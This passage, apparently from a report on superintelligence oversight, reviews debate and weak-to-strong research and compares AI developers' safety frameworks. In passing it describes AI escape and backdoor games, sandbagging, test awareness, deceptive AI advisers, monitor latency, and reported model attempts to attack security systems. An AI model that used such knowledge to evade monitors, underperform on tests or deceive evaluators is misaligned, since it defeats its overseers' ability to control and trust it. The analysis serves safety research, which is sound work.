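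The comparison exaggerates how much better models are at checking answers than at solving problems, because a verdict has only two possible values. If 90% of the answers were wrong, a critic that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a smaller difference on programming and logic puzzles. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the puzzles judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. These figures also exaggerate the difference, because a coin flip would judge about half of the solutions correctly but solve no puzzles.

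Supervisors may be useful without judging a whole piece of work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), written comments from weaker models improved the performance of stronger ones, and the weaker models did not have to provide full solutions or grades.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one depends heavily on the task. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm a checkmate, but confirming that a quiet move in the middle of the game is the best one requires analysing the possible replies, which is most of the work of finding the move.

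Long plans are usually hard to check. To judge a ten-year plan for reforming a health service, a supervisor has to predict how hospitals, doctors and voters will respond to it and to each other. The plan may fail even if every step looks sensible. Waiting for results doesn't help much in training. If a model advises a government on pensions, the effects may take 30 years to appear, and even then nobody will know what would have happened under different advice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervising a model's intermediate steps works well in mathematics, where many steps have answers that someone can verify, but that open-ended work often has no such answers.

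Even in mathematics, checking a proof can require nearly as much knowledge as writing one. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes AI critics that reviewed attempted proofs of open problems. They helped stop incorrect solutions on almost all the problems, but accepted one that human referees rejected because it relied on an unproved technical claim. When the researchers later gave that proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. It rated the gap as serious only after it was shown a human solution. The AI critics also repeatedly rejected a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

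### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, asked whether a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a supervisor that often made mistakes. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy.
2. They had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
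3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the first result and the third that the second one covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as a formula:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

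Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model would reach 90% with perfect supervision, and it reaches 75% with the supervisor's labels. The model has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or half, of the gap. If it had copied all of the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, it would have recovered none.

On 22 sets of language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. The share rose to nearly 80% when they also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the weaker model's labels. On chess puzzles, the larger model recovered more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst for predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, where the larger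 model recovered only about 10%. Reward models do this task, so it is the most relevant to how companies train assistants.

A student can surpass its teacher this way because it already knows a lot from its original training. The labels mainly need to show which task the supervisor wants done. A fluent French speaker given a badly spelled French vocabulary list would probably realise that the aim was to write French, and could then spell the words correctly. Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that weak supervision can draw out existing knowledge in simple two-layer neural networks.

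Burns and colleagues list two reasons why superintelligence might be harder to supervise than GPT-4. First, GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, so its supervisor could draw out knowledge it already had, whereas no human text demonstrates superhuman skill. Second, a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it might learn to repeat its human supervisors' mistakes. GPT-4's supervisor was a smaller model, whose mistakes were probably harder for it to imitate.

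The effect of a wider gap between supervisor and student is also inconsistent, so there is no general trend to extend to superintelligence. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks but less on chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that in image recognition, the share recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student.

The highest recovery so far came from AI agents doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training one small model with labels from an even smaller one. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap in predicting chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

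However, the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that compared them with the correct answers. Nobody would have such a program for work beyond human ability. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly, but also note that such methods tend to exploit features of the data and models on which the agents developed them.

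### Debate with weaker judges

Researchers using weak-to-strong training accept the supervisor's mistakes and hope the student will overcome them, whereas debate is meant to prevent those mistakes. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. If one system hid a flaw in a bridge design, the other could point to the beam that would break, and the judge would only need to check that beam.

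*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a judge can reach the right decision by inspecting very few bits of a debate, even on complex questions. The proof assumes an idealised judge who never misreads those bits.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the main experiments of 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

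The two best-known studies of debate from 2024 differed in what the judge could see. Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a passage hidden from the judge, so a debater could win by quoting the decisive sentence. Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped in that setting, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. A study led by Zachary Kenton extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, and found smaller gains. When the debaters had no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer without a debate. Some of debate's early success therefore came from finding evidence for the judge, which is useful but easier than helping a judge understand something beyond their ability.

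Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case in 2026. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another copy of the model criticised it, and a weaker model that could see the full problem and solution judged the solution. The judge's score gave equal weight to its performance on right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairings, the score was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

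A pairing succeeded only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. One unsuccessful judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said instead. A more capable critic is more likely to meet the first condition, but it may also make claims that the judge can't check. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairings.

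People might be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful.

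This is encouraging, but judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, which left it more room to improve. Combining several people's votes, with more weight on confident voters, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among individual judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, so a developer could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to better-informed supervisors.

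Carro and colleagues found little benefit from debate for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Weaker judges may need a different method. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with two stronger ones.

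### Training with a critic

An oversight method used in training has to keep working while the system adapts to the judge and searches for answers the judge will accept. Ordinary experiments don't test this, because the judge sees a fixed set of answers. In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues therefore also trained the stronger model to criticise its own solutions. They rewarded it as the critic when the judge rejected a solution, and as the author when the judge accepted one.

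| Model and training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Stronger model, trained on the judge's verdicts | 72.6% |
| Stronger model, trained with a critic | 74.7% |
| Stronger model, trained on correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the second row, whereas Burns and colleagues measure it from the supervisor's score. Measured from the supervisor's score, training on the judge's verdicts alone recovered about 56% of the gap, or (72.6 − 66.7) ÷ (77.3 − 66.7), and debate raised this to about 75%. Most of the improvement over the judge therefore did not require a critic.

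The critic's larger benefit was that it kept accuracy near its peak instead of letting it decline as training continued. Developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't depend on good timing is much more useful than a gain of two percentage points implies.

Debate also needed a length limit to work. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every time with long criticisms that impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also prevents critics from explaining complicated errors. A flaw in a superintelligence's design for a power grid, for example, might take far more than 150 words to explain.

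### How oversight changes as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the chance of successful oversight from the difference in ability between the supervisor and the system. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

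They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. A model that is too weak to play gains nothing from a small improvement, a more capable one gains steadily, and one that already plays perfectly has nothing left to gain. Fitting lines to the results gave these estimates for a system rated 400 points above its first supervisor:

| Game | Supervisor's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
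|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden opponent | Helps both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true answer after hearing both sides | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Helps the flaw's author much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps the supervisor, hardly the AI | 9.4% |

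At a 400-point gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer in about 10 out of 11 comparisons. Debate looks much safer than the other games, but its 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

These estimates already allow for recursive oversight, a form of bootstrapping in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. Smaller steps make each success more likely, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a supervisor has a 400-point advantage in some game over an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. To supervise a system 400 points more capable, it could take one large step or several smaller ones:

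| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% |

Two steps are better than one here, but ten are much worse. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs a failed step. If people could notice a failure and retrain the model, adding steps would do less harm. If a trusted model passed on a hidden flaw to its successors, later checks might be less reliable than the table suggests.

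Burns and colleagues had tried a version of this with chess puzzles, using two models of intermediate size. The intermediate steps recovered more of the performance gap than a single large step, but in early tests they helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

The models in these games were instructed to defeat the supervisor, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. The 9.4% figure therefore doesn't measure the chance of controlling a real AI system. The relative slopes are more informative. In three games, greater general ability helped the supervisor more than the system, so oversight could become easier if trusted models improve along with the systems they supervise. In Backdoor Code it helped the system more, though mainly because stronger models more often wrote flaws that worked, and the working flaws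 were no harder to find. Even in the three favourable games, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight generally succeeds less often as the gap between supervisor and system widens.

### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on a goal that Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight. The supervisor should judge an output as well as a person would if they understood all of the system's reasons for it and had unlimited time to think about them. The performance gap here is the difference between this ideal supervisor and a real person, and the aim is to close as much of it as possible.

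Their main example is a form of debate, in which two copies of a system try to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. The copies are equally capable, so the critic keeps up with the author however much the system improves. The judge is still less capable than the critic, so debate narrows the gap between judge and author only if the criticism is easier to understand than the work itself.

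Judging a critique is sometimes much easier than judging the work itself. If the critic names an input that makes a program delete its user's files, the judge can run the program and see. But suppose the critic predicts that an economic plan will cause a banking crisis in eight years, and the plan's author denies it. Deciding which prediction is better may be as hard as assessing the plan. Shah and colleagues would break such a question into smaller ones until a person could answer each of them. They don't show that every important question can be divided this way. They also acknowledge that people can be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling these biases and correcting for them.

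Recursive reward modelling, another proposal, gives some of the judging to AI evaluators. Other evaluators supervise them, in a chain that starts with human judgment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says that this method and debate shift the burden of evaluation in different ways, and that it is too early to rank them for AI agents.

There is good evidence that amplified oversight helps with a modest task, checking facts in AI-generated text. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that choosing between the AI's rating and the person's, based on the AI's confidence, gave better results than using either alone. People also became more accurate with an AI assistant, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The assistant narrows the gap between supervisor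 and system by finding evidence that a person can understand but might have missed. It would help much less if the evidence were a 300-page calculation.

### From current models to superintelligence

Researchers could measure success in the experiments in this section because they knew the correct answers or could calculate them. A superintelligence that outperformed a whole research field would often produce work that nobody could check against a known answer. Developers could still use debate or recursive oversight, but would find it much harder to tell whether the method had stopped working.

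Weak models are also imperfect substitutes for people. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data, while people and a superintelligence might misunderstand each other in quite different ways. Neither encouraging nor discouraging results from AI judges necessarily apply to people. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly failed to help weaker models, so an experiment with only AI judges could underestimate how well debate works.

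The best argument for extrapolating is that people may never have to supervise a superintelligence directly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that each generation of AI could judge the next, which would make their experiment with two related models fairly realistic. But developers would still have to test each step, and the tests would eventually need answers that people can't supply.

Extrapolation is most reasonable where a check does not depend on the ability of whoever produced the work. Lean, for example, can verify a superintelligence's proof the same way it verifies a student's. Supervision may also work somewhat beyond human ability for code with clear tests. The experiments provide almost no evidence about long plans or advice with distant effects, even at today's level of capability. Elasky and colleagues eventually want debate to help with long-term planning, among other areas, but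 they tested only programming and logic.

Researchers could start with old decisions whose results are now known. They could give a model only the information available in 1990, have it propose pension policies and forecast their effects, and see whether judges with AI help prefer the forecasts that came true. The model would have to know nothing about later events, and researchers could check forecasts only for policies that governments adopted. Even a good result would apply only to advice at roughly human level, but the experiment would test supervision on the kind of work that is hardest to check.

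## What do developers' safety frameworks say about superintelligence, and what is missing?

A safety framework is a document that explains how an AI developer will increase its precautions as its systems become more capable. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, stated levels of ability that require new safeguards or a halt. A useful entry for any level needs a measurable trigger, the evidence the developer must have before proceeding, the action it will take if that evidence is lacking, and a named person or body who decides.

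Once the water behind a dam reaches 40 metres, the rules might require the operator to prove that the spillway works or else lower the reservoir. A government inspector would judge the proof, because otherwise the operator would be assessing its own work. The rules specify a water level because without one the operator could always claim that the water isn't high yet.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

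OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its subject is severe harm, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has a High threshold and a Critical one above it. None of the thresholds mentions superintelligence. The nearest substitute is Critical self-improvement, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions:

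- It is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- It makes AI advance by a whole generation, as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and the pace lasts for several months.

An ASI would almost certainly meet the "superhuman" condition, because AI research is a cognitive task. A system that was slightly better than the best AI researcher and mediocre at everything else would also meet it. The threshold could therefore cover an ASI, but it doesn't distinguish between these two systems, which might need very different safeguards.

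The condition about speed could take effect very late. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that about three years of progress could accumulate before it applied. For example, seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 35 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The essay also criticizes OpenAI for not defining "generational improvement" or "several months". OpenAI provides no test for "superhuman" in the other condition either, though it could argue that this condition is meant to give an earlier warning.

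Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework doesn't contain that standard. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch argues more broadly that the passages on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the document commits the company to little.

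OpenAI makes the decision internally. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what to do, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which staffs this process, in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

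OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

### What OpenAI did when a model became Critical

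In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply a Critical entry in its framework for the first time. The entry was for cybersecurity, but it requires the same action as the one for self-improvement, so the episode is the best evidence so far of how the framework's highest level works in practice.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to this and to its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It also stopped many other Astra workloads until it could move them to more isolated computers, but let those that already met the new requirements continue. On 1 September, OpenAI designated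 Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), judged its safeguards good enough for release.

The trigger worked fairly well. Astra had chained exploits to break out of a web browser and run commands on the underlying computer, and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. Those results match what the threshold describes closely enough that OpenAI didn't need to settle how intelligent Astra was in general.

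OpenAI was much vaguer about the evidence it needed to proceed. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had set no public pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether 85% would have been enough, or how much protection the other safeguards had to provide.

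It is also unclear whether OpenAI halted development as the framework requires. The company clearly accepted delays and costs, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it alone decides when it has. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document eleven days after the determination about Astra.

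OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, the cybersecurity rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that could break into every computer on Earth would get the same rating, and thezvi suggests that there should perhaps be a higher level to test for. OpenAI would have to reassess its safeguards if the old assessment no longer applied, but no further threshold would require it to meet a stricter standard.

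GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as being as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. High requires strong security and a report on safeguards against misalignment. The next threshold is a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI has no threshold for a system that can do the work of an ordinary research scientist, although a company could run thousands of copies of it.

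### Anthropic's move from pauses to published risk assessments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a firmer rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one needed. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

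Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and periodic Risk Reports, which outside experts review. It also separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

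thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises on which people had relied, and that this makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He gives it credit for announcing the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, thinks that the specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Anthropic's own defence is that stopping while others continue would not make the world safer.

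That defence is reasonable for a model that adds little to what rivals already offer, but much weaker for an ASI that might act against human interests, because a second such system adds another chance of disaster. Two rival companies could also each continue because the other does.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses automated AI research as its highest trigger, but it sets a lower threshold. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, and Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July, and the company's August Risk Report lists a further update to the threshold.

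In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its planned stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The activation may well show both that the policy works and that the company has reached the situation the policy was meant to prevent.

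### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses AI research as a proxy for superintelligence. Its highest level in that area is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. For a model at this level, the framework calls for very strong security and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, before the company releases the model or uses it widely inside Google. Internal governance bodies judge the safety case.

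The same framework comes closest to discussing superhuman ability when it deals with models that could undermine human control. Google DeepMind proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard. It acknowledges that this monitoring may stop being enough once models can reason effectively in ways people can't monitor, and leaves finding a replacement to future research.

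Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, a few months before it set up a division called Superintelligence Labs. The framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It requires Meta to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes it describes if Meta can't reduce the risk. An AI that took control of a data centre for its own purposes would fall outside the framework unless the case also matched one of those descriptions.

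Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct governs models' behaviour rather than their capability. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These rules apply to every model, including a superintelligent one, so they need no capability threshold. Relying on them requires evidence that a model will follow them even when it could get away with breaking them. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

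| Developer | Nearest entry to ASI | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superhuman AI research, or AI progress at five times the 2024 pace | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic | AI that doubles the rate of progress, as first set in version 3 | Assess the risk and publish a report; may continue if a rival has a comparable model | Anthropic, with outside review |
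| Google DeepMind | AI that can replace any Google team improving AI | Safety case and stronger security | Google's governance bodies |
| Meta | None | Stop, but only for cyber, chemical or biological catastrophes | Meta |
| Microsoft | None; the rules apply at every level | Accept shutdown and obey limits | Microsoft |

The entry is missing partly because of how companies choose which risks to track. OpenAI includes a risk only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm and measure the relevant ability. Unforeseen hazards fail both tests by definition. The rule is sensible for most purposes, since a framework that halted work over dangers nobody could describe would halt all work. But it means the framework can't include the hazards most specific to superintelligence until someone understands them. Google DeepMind's technical safety plan deliberately leaves the same gap.

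Companies also disagree about which known dangers their frameworks should cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it thought the risk needed society-wide solutions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own later that year. An ASI that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything would therefore cross a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework but not in OpenAI's.

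### Safety cases for a system that could do the harm

If an ASI did trigger an entry, the developer would need an argument for going ahead. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it (control), that it wouldn't try (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe (deference). Versions of all four already appear in company documents:

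| Argument | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's August report |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't carry out tasks autonomously | Strong hidden capabilities are unlikely |
| Control | Oversight prevents harm, or the model lacks access | Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm |
| Trustworthiness | The model reliably applies human values or follows instructions | Severe misalignment in all situations is very unlikely |
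| Deference | None | Claude reviewed the assessment |

The simplest safety argument is that a model is unable to cause the harm in question, and it is the first to fail as models improve. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that the limitations of its models had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. By September 2026, it could no longer make this argument about the risk of cyberattacks from Astra. The developer of an ASI could argue from inability only if the harm depended on one of the few tasks that people still did better. Showing this inability would require tests in which the system performed as well as it could, and a system with the goal of appearing harmless would have a reason to underperform.

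A control argument lets the developer assume that the system may be hostile. Testers have a model try to defeat the safeguards and count how often it succeeds. A weak attacker may miss flaws that a stronger one would find, so a convincing test for an ASI would need an attacker of about the same ability. Human responses may also be too slow. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause the activity. A system working at a hundred times human speed could do 100 hours of work in that hour. Developers can avoid this delay by stopping suspicious actions automatically, as OpenAI does for Astra's users, but safety then depends on a program recognising an attack that its designers may not have imagined.

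Control also requires computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. A supervisor capable enough to follow an ASI's work might need as much computing power as the ASI itself.

If an ASI were trustworthy, developers would not need to win such a contest. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. This is progress, but a clean record puts only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean tests. Even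 at a rate of one in a million, a million copies of an ASI that each had one such opportunity would produce about one failure on average.

Even three million tests would show little if the system recognised them as tests. Evidence that an ASI is safe would therefore have to come partly from inside the system, for example from a method of reading its goals that researchers had confirmed on models deliberately given hidden goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its claim about misalignment with experience from earlier models, experiments on deliberately bad training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. A single flaw could weaken several of these kinds of evidence. Anthropic acknowledges one possible flaw, which is that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes.

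When people can't follow the evidence at all, deferring to an AI adviser becomes attractive. If an adviser had judged 1,000 past systems and later events had proved it right about 990 of them, people might reasonably trust its next verdict without understanding the reasons. But those systems were presumably weaker than an ASI, and an adviser that wanted a dangerous successor approved would have every reason to be accurate until then. The developer would therefore first have to show that the adviser was trustworthy. That might be easier than evaluating the ASI directly if the adviser were less capable than the ASI, or if several companies had separately trained advisers that agreed. Claude's review of Anthropic's report has neither advantage. It is useful because people can still check it, and it serves as an additional review rather than the final decision.

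### Earlier warning signs in place of a definition

Since there is no agreement on where superintelligence begins, a framework could use signs that appear earlier. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, recommend triggers based on observable events, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. On this view, a government only has to notice that an ASI might soon be possible, without having to decide whether a particular system is one.

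Different measures of the same sign can disagree, so a company could choose one that keeps it below the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of effort by agents for every workday by a person. Agents therefore did about 76% of the total, which would be well past one half. But they rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they succeeded at only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

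A more precise trigger helps with this, but it again depends on measurements that may not be reliable. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, exceeds two months. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

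Companies could also stay just short of a trigger without becoming any safer. If the trigger were "fully automated" research, a company could avoid it by keeping one employee to approve each experiment. OpenAI's condition about the speed of progress is harder to evade this way, which is an advantage even though it applies so late.

Sarma and colleagues answer much of this well by arguing that crossing a trigger should prompt people to reassess their plans. A false alarm then means a few weeks of review instead of a year of lost research, so the trigger can be earlier and less precise. They also recommend following several indicators at once and updating them often. This is a sensible use of warning signs, but it doesn't replace an entry for the highest level. Somebody still has to decide what evidence would justify continuing after the reassessment, and that evidence may be different for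 an automated coder and an ASI.

The signs also might not appear, because a company could reach superintelligence through years of steady human-led research, without any burst of automation. Automation looks like the more likely route for now, since OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

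### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

The other response is to take the decision away from the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that called on the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation for the leading developers:

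- They would have to assess the risks of their systems.
- Outsiders would test the systems, and some evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The government could block risky training.
- A much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it helped to build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan's main improvement on the existing frameworks is that a company could no longer be the only judge of its own evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supports something similar in Business Today's *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*. He argues that confidence in safety should limit how far companies scale up AI, and that auditors, governments or international bodies could eventually enforce this.

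The wait would matter most when progress was fastest. OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement is a generation every four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If all development stopped during the wait, the times would be:

| Time to build a generation | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 29 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 17 weeks |

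A wait this long would reduce a fivefold acceleration to between 1.2 and 1.6 times the 2024 pace. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

The rule's effect depends on what counts as "much stronger". A company that improved its model by 10% ten times in a row would make it about 2.6 times as good, but might never have to wait if the rule compared each model only with the one before. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this, if someone could measure the difference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

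David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He has a point, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and might shape the tests around their own methods. The plan's defenders can answer that it targets the leading developers, who would bear the delays themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call in September, but their support is weak evidence either way, because established companies would support a rule that protected them as readily as one that protected the public.

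Foreign competition is a more serious objection. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in 2025 that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind. If that is right and those developers don't wait, two to four 90-day waits could use up the whole lead. The employees' letter proposes an international effort to address this. Without one, a government would face the same pressure that led Anthropic to weaken its own commitment, although it could respond with export controls and diplomacy.

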